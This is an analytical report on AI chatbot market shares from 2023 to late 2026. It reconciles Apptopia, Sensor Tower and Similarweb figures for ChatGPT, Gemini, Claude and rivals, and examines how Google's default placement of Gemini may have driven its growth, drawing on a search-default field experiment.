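Blacker reported that ChatGPT had a 45.3% share in Apptopia's data for January 2026. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) put it at 78.5% in December 2025. Both figures are shares of daily app users. Cohen and colleagues counted seven apps, as did Apptopia's main comparison at the time.

Geographic coverage explains almost half of the 33-point gap. Cohen and colleagues used worldwide data. Blacker didn't say where the 45.3% applied, and neither did Nolan (2026), who repeated it in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. But Kantrowitz (2026), who got the numbers from Apptopia, reported in *New Data* that they covered daily users in the United States. In February, Blacker put ChatGPT's share at 42% in the US and 57% worldwide, a difference of 15 points, so Apptopia's worldwide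 figure for January was probably about 60%.

That leaves about 18 points. The one-month difference in dates might account for 3 of them, since ChatGPT's worldwide share in Apptopia's data had been falling by a little under 3 points a month. Most of the other 15 probably reflect different estimates of the same use, because Cohen and colleagues used Sensor Tower's data.

Apptopia's numbers have been inconsistent. In Apptopia's January brief, Blacker put ChatGPT at about 35% of daily app users in the US and close to 50% worldwide. A month later the US figure was 45.3%, even though Apptopia also found that ChatGPT was losing daily US users throughout that period. The firm may have changed its comparison set or its model, but it did not explain the difference.

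Apptopia's user counts also look far too low. Copilot had around 10% of daily US app users in February and 1.1 million daily users in March, which implies about 11 million across all the apps. Meta AI's 2 million users and 18% share in July (Blacker 2026, in *GenAI Chatbots*) imply the same total. ChatGPT's 38.1% share in April would then be only about 4 million people a day, but Similarweb estimated that 63.7 million Americans used the ChatGPT app in May. If both figures were right, only about 7% of the app's monthly users would open it on a given day, while Cohen and colleagues found 43.5% worldwide.

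A method that misses most of ChatGPT's users could easily miss a different proportion of Gemini's, which would distort their market shares.

Sensor Tower's numbers for ChatGPT are easier to reconcile with OpenAI's. Cohen and colleagues give 392 million daily users and a daily-to-monthly ratio of 43.5%, which imply about 900 million monthly users in December. OpenAI had announced more than 800 million weekly users in October. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about 370 million monthly app users, roughly half of the more than 750 million that Alphabet announced in early February. The 79% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for separate chatbot apps, but it understates Gemini as a whole, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

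There is no standard way to convert a US share into a worldwide one. ChatGPT's share of app users in Apptopia's data is lower in the US than worldwide, but its share of web visits is higher in the US. Web shares also vary widely between countries. Among the 18 countries that Momentic broke out for September 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits to the seven websites was 17.7% in China and ranged from 43.5% in Italy to 68.2% in the United Kingdom in the other 17.

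### Daily users, monthly users and time

Sensor Tower's data also produced a much lower figure than 79% at almost the same time. Its estimate of ChatGPT's share of worldwide monthly users across apps and websites stayed above 50% through January 2026 and fell below it in March. Much of the gap comes from counting monthly instead of daily users.

Cohen and colleagues found that on a typical day in December 2025, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened the app, compared with 17% of Gemini's and 19.5% of Claude's. ChatGPT had 86% of the three apps' daily users worldwide. Dividing each app's daily users by its percentage to get its monthly users gives ChatGPT only 70% of the monthly total. Sensor Tower's broader measure also includes websites and Meta AI, which probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

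Digital Today reported the user counts behind the 46.4%: 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These counts imply a total of nearly 2.4 billion across all the chatbots in the set, again counting each person once for every chatbot they used.

ChatGPT's share is higher when measured by time spent than by number of users. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly use as about 215 minutes per ChatGPT user, 100 per Gemini user and 120 per Claude user. Multiplying these by the May user counts gives ChatGPT 71% of the time people spent on the three chatbots, compared with 55% of their summed users. The calculation is rough because the minutes may cover only apps.

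### Adding Meta AI or Doubao

Adding a chatbot to the comparison set lowers every other share by the same proportion. If the new chatbot has a share m of the enlarged set, each existing share is multiplied by (1 − m).

Apptopia added Meta AI to its US comparison in the July 2026 edition of *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) because it had become the fourth-biggest chatbot app, with 15% of daily US app users in June. If Meta AI's share had already been that high in April, including it would have reduced ChatGPT's April share from 38.1% to 32.4%.

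The change also affected the rankings. The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) ranked Meta AI second in August, with 17.7% of daily US app users to Gemini's 17.2%. Without Meta AI in the set, Gemini would have been second with 20.9%. Apptopia cautioned that this ranking covers only mobile apps and that people can use Gemini in other ways, which is also true of Meta AI.

Counting Doubao, the chatbot owned by TikTok's founder ByteDance, makes a much larger difference worldwide. Doubao had 382 million monthly app users in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Adding those users to Sensor Tower's total for May would lower ChatGPT's share of worldwide users from 46.4% to about 40%.

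The effect on sessions would be even greater. At 72 uses each, Doubao's users would generate about 27.5 billion uses a month. If QuestMobile's uses are equivalent to Graphite's sessions, adding this one app would lower ChatGPT's worldwide share for September from 81% to about 60%.

Western data may also miss much of the Chinese use of the chatbots they cover. QuestMobile counted 130 million monthly users of DeepSeek's app in China, which would be 5.5% of Sensor Tower's worldwide total, but Digital Today's report put DeepSeek below 5%. At September's average of 65.9 uses each, those users would generate 8.6 billion uses a month. That is more than 10% of Graphite's total, a share that supposedly no rival to ChatGPT reached. BOND warned that data for China might be incomplete when it presented earlier Sensor Tower app figures in 2025.

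Whether to include Doubao depends on the purpose. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, so a figure for worldwide AI use that ignores them is seriously incomplete. But ChatGPT's app was not available in China as of May 2025, and someone choosing a chatbot in France is unlikely to consider Doubao, so it makes more sense to leave China out altogether when studying competition. Several worldwide comparisons include DeepSeek's Chinese users but not Doubao's, which suits neither purpose.

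三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) notes that QuestMobile's Chinese ranking excludes the assistants that phone makers build into their own devices.

### Which figure to use

| Question | Most suitable measure | Figure for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use it? | The company's own count | 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, September 2026 |
| What proportion of AI users does it reach? | A survey of use in the past month | 85.7% of US AI users, June 2026 |
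| How many rely on it most? | A survey of primary assistants | 58.2% of US AI users, June 2026 |
| How is its position on the web changing? | Web visits, with a fixed set of sites | 56.6% of visits to seven websites worldwide, October 2026 |
| How often do people turn to it, including on phones? | Web visits plus app sessions | Over 81% for six chatbots worldwide, September 2026 |

The last figure is the least certain because it depends on app estimates that Graphite could not check. The 46.4% figure is useful for comparing the chatbots' audience sizes across phones and computers, but it does not mean ChatGPT reaches fewer than half of chatbot users.

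### What no public figure shows

None of these shares includes all the use of chatbots inside search engines, phones and office programs. Momentic notes that people mostly use Copilot in Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365, so Copilot's 0.7% of worldwide visits to the seven websites in October is a poor measure of its total use. Anyone counting embedded use would also have to decide what qualifies, for example whether to include people who scroll past an AI summary in search results.

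There is also no comparable count of prompts, the individual requests people make. Graphite cites 2.5 billion daily prompts for ChatGPT in October 2025 and estimates about 40 billion ChatGPT sessions a month, which works out to roughly two prompts per session. Without the same figures for Claude or Gemini, it is impossible to tell whether a chatbot with fewer sessions handles longer conversations.

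Counting prompts would still give a request for a synonym the same weight as one for a working computer program, although the program is usually worth far more to the user.

No public source counts each person once across all chatbots, apps and websites. The OECD team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* comes closest, but it covers only three chatbots' websites.

Finally, market shares don't show why they changed. In October 2026, worldwide web visits rose by 241 million for Claude and 127 million for ChatGPT. Claude's additional visits could have come from use that would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, from growth in the overall market, or from both. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to distinguish these possibilities. To learn why people switched, they would also have to ask them or compare them with similar people who had no reason to switch.

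## How the shares moved from 2023 to late 2026

Similarweb's estimates of web visits go back to ChatGPT's launch, which makes them the best basis for a history of the market, even though they leave out phone apps. Momentic uses them to calculate shares of visits to seven chatbot websites from February 2025 onward. For 2023 and 2024 there are only separate Similarweb articles, each with its own selection of chatbots, so the earlier figures do not form a continuous series with these:

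| Share of worldwide web visits (%) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | Grok | Perplexity | Copilot | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 6,040 |
| May 2025 | 79.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6,350 |
| October 2025 | 73.1 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5,580 |
| January 2026 | 64.5 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4,740 |
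| April 2026 | 54.7 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3,840 |
| July 2026 | 55.3 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3,920 |
| October 2026 | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3,970 |

### 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT extends its lead

ChatGPT's website drew 266 million visits in December 2022, 617 million in January 2023 and 1.8 billion in May, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT's First Birthday is November 30*. Traffic then fell for the first time, to 1.4 billion visits in August, and recovered to 1.7 billion by October. Many people attributed the dip to school holidays.

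Character.AI, where people talk with fictional or historical characters, was the second-largest AI chat website in February 2023. It had about 3 million visits a day, while ChatGPT had 40.7 million. But Similarweb estimated that an average visit lasted 26.5 minutes on Character.AI and 7.4 minutes on ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore had almost 14 times as many visits but less than 4 times as much total visit time.

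Similarweb's *As ChatGPT Growth Flattened in May, Google Bard Rose 187%* gives the fullest comparison for 2023. That May, ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits, Character.AI 281.4 million and Bard (now Gemini) 142.6 million. Bing had 1.25 billion, but that figure includes ordinary searches, because Microsoft's chatbot, then called Bing Chat, was part of the search engine.

ChatGPT's share of visits to the three general-purpose chatbots was between 56%, if every visit to Bing involved the chatbot, and 93%, if none did. The true figure was probably much closer to 93%, because Bing's US traffic was only 5.9% higher than a year earlier, before it had a chatbot. That increase may understate use of the chatbot, though, since people who already searched with Bing could have tried it without adding visits.

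ChatGPT's share is lower when other kinds of generative AI products are counted alongside chatbots. It had 60% of the traffic to the 50 most popular generative AI websites in a 2023 ranking by the venture capital firm a16z, which included image generators and writing tools, according to The Decoder's *Web statistics show that generative AI is mostly ChatGPT hype*.

Bard gained some ground that winter. In early 2024 a16z put ChatGPT's visits at roughly five times Bard's. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February. Similarweb's *ChatGPT, Custom GPTs, and AI Chat Challengers* reported that the new site drew 51.7 million unique visitors that month, more than Bard ever had.

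Then ChatGPT pulled away again. Similarweb's *Rapid Growth Continues for ChatGPT, Google's NotebookLM* gives visits for October 2024 along with growth over the previous year, so it is possible to work out the figures for October 2023 as well:

| Worldwide web visits (millions) | October 2023 | Share of the four | October 2024 | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,714 | 85% | 3,700 | 89% |
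| Bard, later Gemini | 245 | 12% | 292 | 7% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 2% | 91 | 2% |
| Claude | 17 | 1% | 84 | 2% |

Claude and Perplexity grew faster than ChatGPT in percentage terms, but they started from such small numbers that their growth made little difference to the shares. ChatGPT gained nearly 2 billion monthly visits in a year, while the other three together gained about 175 million. Copilot's separate website had 69.4 million visits in October 2024, partly because Microsoft had begun to redirect Bing's chat users there. Including that site lowers ChatGPT's share to 87%.

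### February to August 2025: a plateau

Similarweb's own share tracker covers the same seven chatbots plus a category for others. It put ChatGPT's share at 87.2% in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. Momentic's series put it at 76.5% in February 2025.

DeepSeek accounts for nearly all of that drop. Its app came out in January 2025, and in February its website received 12.1% of visits to the seven chatbots. If DeepSeek's visits are excluded, ChatGPT's February share is 87.0%, almost exactly what it was in December.

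DeepSeek's share then halved by May, while ChatGPT's rose to 79.0% and stayed at 78% to 79% through August. ChatGPT was slowly losing share to other rivals, but the visits it regained after DeepSeek's launch spike hid the loss. With DeepSeek left out, ChatGPT's share fell from 87.0% in February to 84.3% in May. Gemini's share of all seven rose from 5.6% in February to 9.5% in July.

ChatGPT's traffic was still growing quickly during these months. The Decoder reported about 5.9 billion visits in September 2025, about 60% more than in October 2024.

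### September 2025 to May 2026: the fall

That growth nearly stopped in the autumn. *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*, Muppidi's article for The Information, reports Sensor Tower data showing that Gemini's web visits doubled between August and November 2025 while ChatGPT's rose about 1%. The Sensor Tower data are a helpful second source because most other accounts of the period use Similarweb.

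ChatGPT's average daily visits fell from about 203 million in early December to 158 million in early January, while Gemini's stayed between 55 and 60 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google's Gemini gains ground, data shows* (2026). If Gemini's visits were constant at 57.5 million, ChatGPT's share of the two chatbots' combined visits fell from 78% to 73% solely because its own visits declined.

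The dip in visits was mostly temporary. ChatGPT had 5.35 billion visits in February 2026, or about 191 million a day, but The Decoder reported that its share had fallen further, to 61.7%. Gemini's share had reached 24.4%.

Claude accounted for much of the next change in share. It had only 2.3% of visits in January, but its visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and 824 million in April. Between January and April, ChatGPT's share fell by 9.8 percentage points, while Claude's rose by 5.9 and Gemini's by 4.1. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes Gemini as the main beneficiary of ChatGPT's decline, which is right for the year to May 2026 as a whole but not for its last few months.

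ChatGPT reached its lowest share, 53.7%, in May. Its website had about 5.57 billion visits that month, 10% fewer than in October 2025. PPC Land reported that Similarweb's own tracker showed a share of 52.7% for late May.

### Since May 2026: ChatGPT recovers and Claude grows

Over the next four months ChatGPT regained 3.7 points, reaching 57.4% in September. Its share rose from May to July because its visits fell less than those of its six rivals, by about 2% compared with about 8%. ChatGPT's visits then grew from roughly 5.45 billion in July to 5.9 billion in September.

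Gemini's visits peaked at 2.90 billion in May. Its share peaked at 28.6% in June and fell in each of the next four months. Total visits to the seven websites were almost the same in September as in May, so ChatGPT's gain of about 350 million monthly visits closely matched its rivals' combined loss, though the gain didn't necessarily come from people who had left those rivals.

Claude's visits stayed between 947 million and 1.01 billion a month from May to September, then rose 24% in October to 1.25 billion, after Anthropic released three new models in quick succession. Weekday visits grew during the month, from about 43 million a day in early October to 49 million near the end.

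These seem to be real visits to the chatbot, unlike many in Copilot's spring surge. The proportion of Claude's visits that ended immediately fell slightly in October, from 28.0% to 27.2%.

The series ends in October. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) reported a Similarweb share of 56.4% for ChatGPT in the middle of that month, close to Momentic's final figure of 56.6%. Claude had 296 million visits in the last full week of October. At that rate, it would get about 1.27 billion over the 30 days of November, so its monthly total could rise a little even if its weekly visits had stopped growing.

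### Rivals' growth and ChatGPT's share

ChatGPT had almost as many web visits in October 2026 as a year earlier, but its share was 16.5 points lower. A few of the 2025 figures in this table come from working backward from Momentic's growth rates, so they are approximate:

| Worldwide web visits (millions) | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6,170 | 6,050 | −120 |
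| Gemini | 1,180 | 2,640 | +1,460 |
| Claude | 197 | 1,250 | +1,050 |
| DeepSeek | 355 | 373 | +18 |
| Perplexity | 219 | 88 | −131 |
| Grok | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| Copilot | 108 | 80 | −28 |
| Total | 8,430 | 10,680 | +2,250 |

A simple calculation separates the effect of ChatGPT's own lost visits from that of its rivals' growth. If ChatGPT had kept its 6.17 billion visits and its rivals had still reached 4.63 billion, its share would have been:

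6.17 ÷ (6.17 + 4.63) = 57.1%

Rivals' growth accounts for about 16 of the 16.5 percentage points of share that ChatGPT lost, and its own loss of 120 million visits accounts for the other half point. The rivals' combined visits roughly doubled, from 2.26 billion to 4.63 billion. ChatGPT's visits would have had to double as well, to about 12.6 billion, to keep its share at 73%.

The result depends somewhat on which months are compared. Between October 2025 and May 2026, ChatGPT lost about 600 million monthly visits, which by the same calculation accounts for about 2.5 points of its 19-point fall in share. Similarweb's explanation, that a leader with flat traffic appears to decline when the whole category grows, is mostly right for this period too, but ChatGPT's traffic was not quite flat.

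The calculation doesn't show what would have happened without the rivals' growth. Gemini and Claude together gained 2.5 billion monthly visits. People may have made those visits only because the two chatbots suited some new purpose, or because Google put Gemini in front of people who would never have looked for a chatbot. If so, the growth was market expansion and took no visits from ChatGPT. But if the same people would otherwise have chosen ChatGPT, it would have had up to 8.6 billion visits, and the growth was diversion even though ChatGPT never had those visits.

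Many people may also have switched chatbots in ways the totals don't show. If 50 million people left ChatGPT for Gemini and 50 million newcomers with similar habits replaced them, ChatGPT's visits would not have changed.

Many people started using chatbots during this period. According to the OECD team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the proportion of the population that visited ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on the web rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026, on average across the countries studied. Each person is counted only once, so the increase can't come from users adding a second chatbot.

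Similarweb's totals also suggest that growth in visits came more from newcomers than from heavier use. In the year to May 2026, visits to generative AI websites rose 70% and unique visitors rose 57%, so visits per visitor rose only about 8%. But an influx of newcomers doesn't show whether Gemini took potential users from ChatGPT, because a person whose first chatbot is Gemini might otherwise have started with ChatGPT.

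### The same period in app and user data

ChatGPT's web visits were level over the year to October 2026, but its total use almost certainly grew. Graphite estimated that combined web and app sessions for the six chatbots in its set rose 37% in the year to September 2026, to 76 billion, EconoTimes reported. The total a year earlier was therefore about 55.5 billion. ChatGPT alone had 61.35 billion sessions in September 2026, 11% more than that earlier total for all six. If Graphite's app estimates are sound, ChatGPT's own sessions must have grown by more than 11%.

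Sensor Tower's count of users across apps and websites shows ChatGPT's share falling more gradually than its share of web visits. Mehta (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*, reported the findings for TechCrunch. An industry guide by Digital Applied (2026) gives the series from that coverage:

| ChatGPT's share, worldwide | December 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
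| Monthly users of app or website (Sensor Tower) | 65.3% | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Web visits (Similarweb's tracker) | 87.2% | 68% | 52.7% |

Over the 17 months, ChatGPT lost 29% of its original share of users and 40% of its original share of visits. Most of the gap between these two declines appeared after December 2025. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's phone audience, which only Sensor Tower's measure includes, held up better than its website traffic.

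Sensor Tower's three readings are too few to establish that ChatGPT's decline was "remarkably steady", as Digital Applied calls it. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* dates the steady decline to September 2025, which agrees with the web data. The Sensor Tower readings end in May 2026, so they can't confirm ChatGPT's later recovery.

Several rivals look different in US app data. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimates of growth in monthly US app users over the year to May 2026: 435% for Meta AI, 349% for Claude, 117% for Grok, 94% for Perplexity, 87% for ChatGPT and 31% for Gemini. Perplexity's worldwide web visits fell by 60% in the year to October, so some of its users may have moved to the app. Momentic's series doesn't include Meta AI, the fastest-growing app.

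Similarweb and Apptopia disagree about Gemini's app growth. Similarweb estimates that Gemini's US app audience grew much more slowly than ChatGPT's. Fortune reported Apptopia figures in which Gemini's share of daily app users rose from 14.7% in January 2025 to 25.2% a year later. The periods overlap by only about half, and Similarweb's measure is monthly rather than daily, but the estimates are still hard to reconcile. Apptopia's user counts look far too low, which is a reason to prefer Similarweb here. Gemini's gains on the web are much better established than any gains on American phones.

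### What the companies report

OpenAI and Alphabet have each announced user totals several times:

| Product | Unit | Earlier counts | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weekly users | More than 800 million, October 2025; 900 million, February 2026 | 1.2 billion, 29 September 2026 |
| Gemini app | Monthly users | More than 750 million, early February 2026 | 950 million, 22 July 2026 |

The February count for ChatGPT comes from IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

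ChatGPT's weekly users increased by nearly half in a year when its web visits fell 2%, so either most of the new users came through the app or people visited the website less often. The timing of the growth also fits the web data, as ChatGPT added roughly 100 million weekly users in the four months to February, when it was losing share quickly, and 300 million in the next seven months.

ChatGPT must have at least as many monthly users as weekly users, so it had at least 250 million more monthly users in September than Alphabet had reported for Gemini in July. Its lead in web visits was larger, at 2.3 times Gemini's traffic in October.

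Alphabet's count grew by about 200 million between February and July 2026, although Gemini's web visits began to fall after May. Growth in the use of Gemini's app may have made up for the drop in visits, or most of the increase may have come earlier in the period.

### Concentration

The HHI for web visits fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, equivalent to going from 1.6 equal-sized firms to 2.6. The fall was almost entirely due to ChatGPT, whose squared share dropped by about 3,250 points, while the growth of Gemini and Claude added back about 760. For comparison, the five websites in Similarweb's October 2024 figures, including Copilot's, give an HHI of about 7,700.

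The index was about 3,780 in May 2026 and has since risen slightly, to 3,970 in October. Concentration increased even as Claude, the third-largest chatbot, grew from 8.2% in April to 11.7% in October. Claude's growth added only 70 points to the index, while ChatGPT's gain of less than 2 percentage points added about 210 and Gemini's decline subtracted about 140.

Even at its lowest, the index was more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Sensor Tower found a similar pattern in AI assistant apps, where the three largest accounted for 89% of the time people spent.

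### Differences between countries

Worldwide shares conceal large national differences. The figures below are for September 2026, except those for the United States, which are for October:

| Share of visits to the seven websites (%) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 68.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 5,030 |
| India | 64.1 | 20.2 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 4,660 |
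| United States | 62.9 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 4,460 |
| Japan | 55.6 | 35.5 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 4,390 |
| Russia | 43.6 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 32.1 | 3,160 |
| Italy | 43.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3,960 |
| China | 17.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 73.2 | Not meaningful |

Gemini leads in Italy by only 1.3 points, which is within the likely error of the estimates. It comes close to ChatGPT in Vietnam and Turkey. In the English-speaking countries Gemini is much weaker and Claude is stronger. Claude is ahead of Gemini in Australia, at 15.5% to 12.5%, and in October it trailed Gemini by less than 2 points in the United States.

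Italy's index is almost the same as the worldwide one, even though its two leading chatbots have nearly equal shares, because two shares of about 44% add roughly as much to the index as shares of 57% and 25%. Russia has the lowest index of the countries in the table because DeepSeek gets nearly a third of visits there.

ChatGPT's web traffic has grown in the United States and shrunk elsewhere. Its US visits rose 14% in the year to October 2026, to 1.22 billion, so its visits from all other countries must have fallen by about 5%, from roughly 5.1 billion to 4.8 billion. Its US share still dropped, from about 75% to 62.9%, because Gemini's visits there doubled and Claude's nearly quintupled.

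Chatbot use has spread quickly in some of the countries where Gemini is strongest. The OECD team found that the proportion of people using chatbots grew fastest in Japan and Turkey in 2025, more than doubling in both. In September 2026, Gemini had 35.5% of visits in Japan and 43.0% in Turkey. These figures are consistent with Gemini having attracted many first-time users, but two countries are too few to rule out coincidence.

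The figures for China are a poor guide to which chatbots people there use. DeepSeek's 73.2% is its share of visits to seven websites, and no other Chinese company owns any of them. Momentic's data suggest that the seven sites together received only about 220 million visits from China in September, roughly 2% of the worldwide total. Excluding China would raise ChatGPT's worldwide share by less than 1 point.

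Most chatbot use in China is in domestic apps. By QuestMobile's counts, DeepSeek has about a quarter of monthly app users when its users and Doubao's are added together, and its share would be smaller if China's other chatbots were included.

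## Google's distribution of Gemini through search, Android and Chrome

ChatGPT's website had 8.1 times as many worldwide visits as Gemini's in August 2025, but only 1.9 times as many in May 2026, according to Momentic. A common explanation is that Google put Gemini inside products people already used, which OpenAI could not do. Good evidence from the search engine market shows that such placement can change what people use, but it is harder to show that it caused most of Gemini's rise.

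### How a default turns into use

To use ChatGPT on a new Android phone, a person usually has to think of it, find it in the app store, install it and perhaps create an account. Google can remove most of those steps for Gemini. The app may come preinstalled, and if Gemini is the default assistant, holding down a button or saying "Hey Google" opens it. Most Android owners are already signed in to a Google account, which also works for Gemini. People who weren't planning to use a chatbot may also come across one on Google's search page, where an AI answer often appears above the links and a click can start a conversation.

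Android lets people set another company's app as their assistant, but they have to install it and find the right setting. Each step deters some people, especially those with only a mild preference for another assistant.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 phone buyers would download a chatbot, while 600 would open one that was already on the phone. If a fifth of those who try it keep using it, preinstallation raises the number of regular users from 20 to 120. But many of the 600 may just be curious or have pressed the button by mistake. If only one in twenty of the 600 keeps using it, preinstallation raises the number from 20 to just 30.

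Gemini's position as a default on Android is probably weaker than Google Search's position in Chrome. A browser's default search engine receives every search that people type into the address bar, while a default assistant receives only the requests of people who press its button. Users can also keep ChatGPT on the same home screen, one tap away.

### Gemini's entry points

Google opened most of Gemini's entry points before its web traffic took off:

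| Entry point | Date | Does using it add to visits to Gemini's website? |
|---|---|---|
| Android app, which can replace Google Assistant | February 2024 | No |
| AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | May 2024, in the United States | No |
| Side panel in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs | June 2024 for paying customers; included in standard business plans from January 2025 | No |
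| Side button on Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones | January 2025 | No |
| AI Mode, a chatbot-style page within Google Search | May 2025, for all US users | No |
| Panel in the Chrome browser | May 2025 for US subscribers; September 2025 for other US desktop users | Unclear |

In March 2025 Google announced that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones later that year. In December it extended the changeover into 2026. The replacement could inflate the number of Gemini users, because someone who has long used Google Assistant to set timers might become a Gemini user without changing their habits, if Alphabet counts such requests.

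Google also pays for placement. In April 2025, one of its executives testified in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) cites the Samsung contract as a sign that Google had already changed how it wrote such contracts after losing the first stage of the case.

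A question in AI Mode counts as a visit to Google Search, not to Gemini's website. Alphabet's monthly user count covers the Gemini app, and the company has reported audiences for AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. It is less clear whether the count includes people who use Gemini only in Chrome's panel or in Gmail.

Most of these entry points therefore can't raise Gemini's web visits directly, though they may do so indirectly by making people familiar with Gemini. Momentic says that some of Gemini's web visits come through links in other Google products, and that Gemini's share can rise or fall when Google changes those links.

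### A field experiment on search defaults

The best causal evidence on defaults comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues studied how much of Google's lead over Bing comes from better quality and how much from habit, inattention and ignorance of the alternative. In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users through Prolific, the platform Zou later used, and had them install a browser extension that recorded where they searched. The final analysis covers 1,461 people. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google.

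The researchers randomly assigned Google users to four groups:

| Group | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Instructions for changing bookmarks | No change in market shares |
| Active Choice | Participants had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default Change | $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no further instructions | 81% accepted; Bing's share among those who switched was still 46% after two months |
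| Switch Bonus | $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, followed by a required choice | Of those who switched for $10, 33% kept Bing |

Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect, because most Google users believed that they preferred Google. Using Bing for two weeks changed many of their minds. In a later survey, 66% of the people who had actively decided to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

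People who accepted the money may have disliked Bing less from the start, so the 1.2% and 33% are not directly comparable. But 58% of those offered $10 switched, so about 19% of everyone offered the money ended up choosing Bing (58% × 33%), which is still about 16 times the rate in the Active Choice group.

The Default Change group also shows the effect of inattention. Its members could return to Google after two days, but many took weeks to do so or never did. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

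Many participants also had only weak preferences. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks. Others had strong preferences, and even an offer of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of search engine choice. For people who start with a given default, the alternative's market share is:

share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

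φ is the proportion of people who never reconsider the default, and Δ is how much better people believe the alternative is (negative if worse). σ is the switching cost, and multiplying it by (1 − δ) spreads it over the future periods in which the person benefits from the switch. Because tastes differ, the function S converts the result into the proportion who prefer the alternative among the people who do reconsider. If 34% of people never reconsidered and 15% of the rest preferred Bing, Bing's share would be 0.66 × 15%, or about 10%.

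The 34% is the researchers' actual estimate of φ. They found that the cost of switching was negligible, so the main obstacles were inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing. They then used the model to predict the effects of several policies on the US desktop market:

| Change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on consumers, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | From 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 |
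| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | Up 1.3 points | Modest gain |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | Up 15 points | Almost no change |

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) revised the first of these estimates, the gain in Bing's share from correcting beliefs and removing frictions, from 15 points in the paper's original version to 13. The 15 points in the last row of the table are a separate result, for the delayed choice screen.

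Both versions support the conclusion that exposure to an alternative shifts more searches than a choice screen does. Imposing Bing would shift far more, but it would be much worse for people who strongly prefer Google and never get around to switching back.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Its participants were more educated than the average American adult, and people who take paid surveys may respond more to small payments. Three of the researchers previously worked at Microsoft Research, another has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing search logs for a separate part of the study.

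### From search engines to chatbots

People have to use a chatbot to learn how good it is, as with a search engine, so exposure should matter for chatbots too. Google can expose almost anyone to Gemini. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026).

In search, defaults protect the leader by keeping people from discovering Bing, but among chatbots they help a challenger. This is because ChatGPT, the most famous chatbot, is not tied to a phone operating system or search engine. Gemini's position on Android therefore resembles Bing's in the experiment, where a new default led Google users to try a search engine they had underrated.

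The experiment also included a few existing Bing users, who already had the less popular product. When the researchers made them choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google. They learned little from using Google because they already had a fairly accurate idea of its quality. Most ChatGPT users may know less about Gemini than Bing users know about Google, but Android owners with Gemini as their default have almost certainly heard of ChatGPT, the main alternative.

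The biggest difference is that the search model assumes people use one search engine at a time. This was nearly true in the experiment, where only 6.6% of users did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default. Chatbot users are much less exclusive, and most of the US AI users in Zou's survey had used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month. A new default can therefore make Gemini someone's second chatbot without reducing their use of the first.

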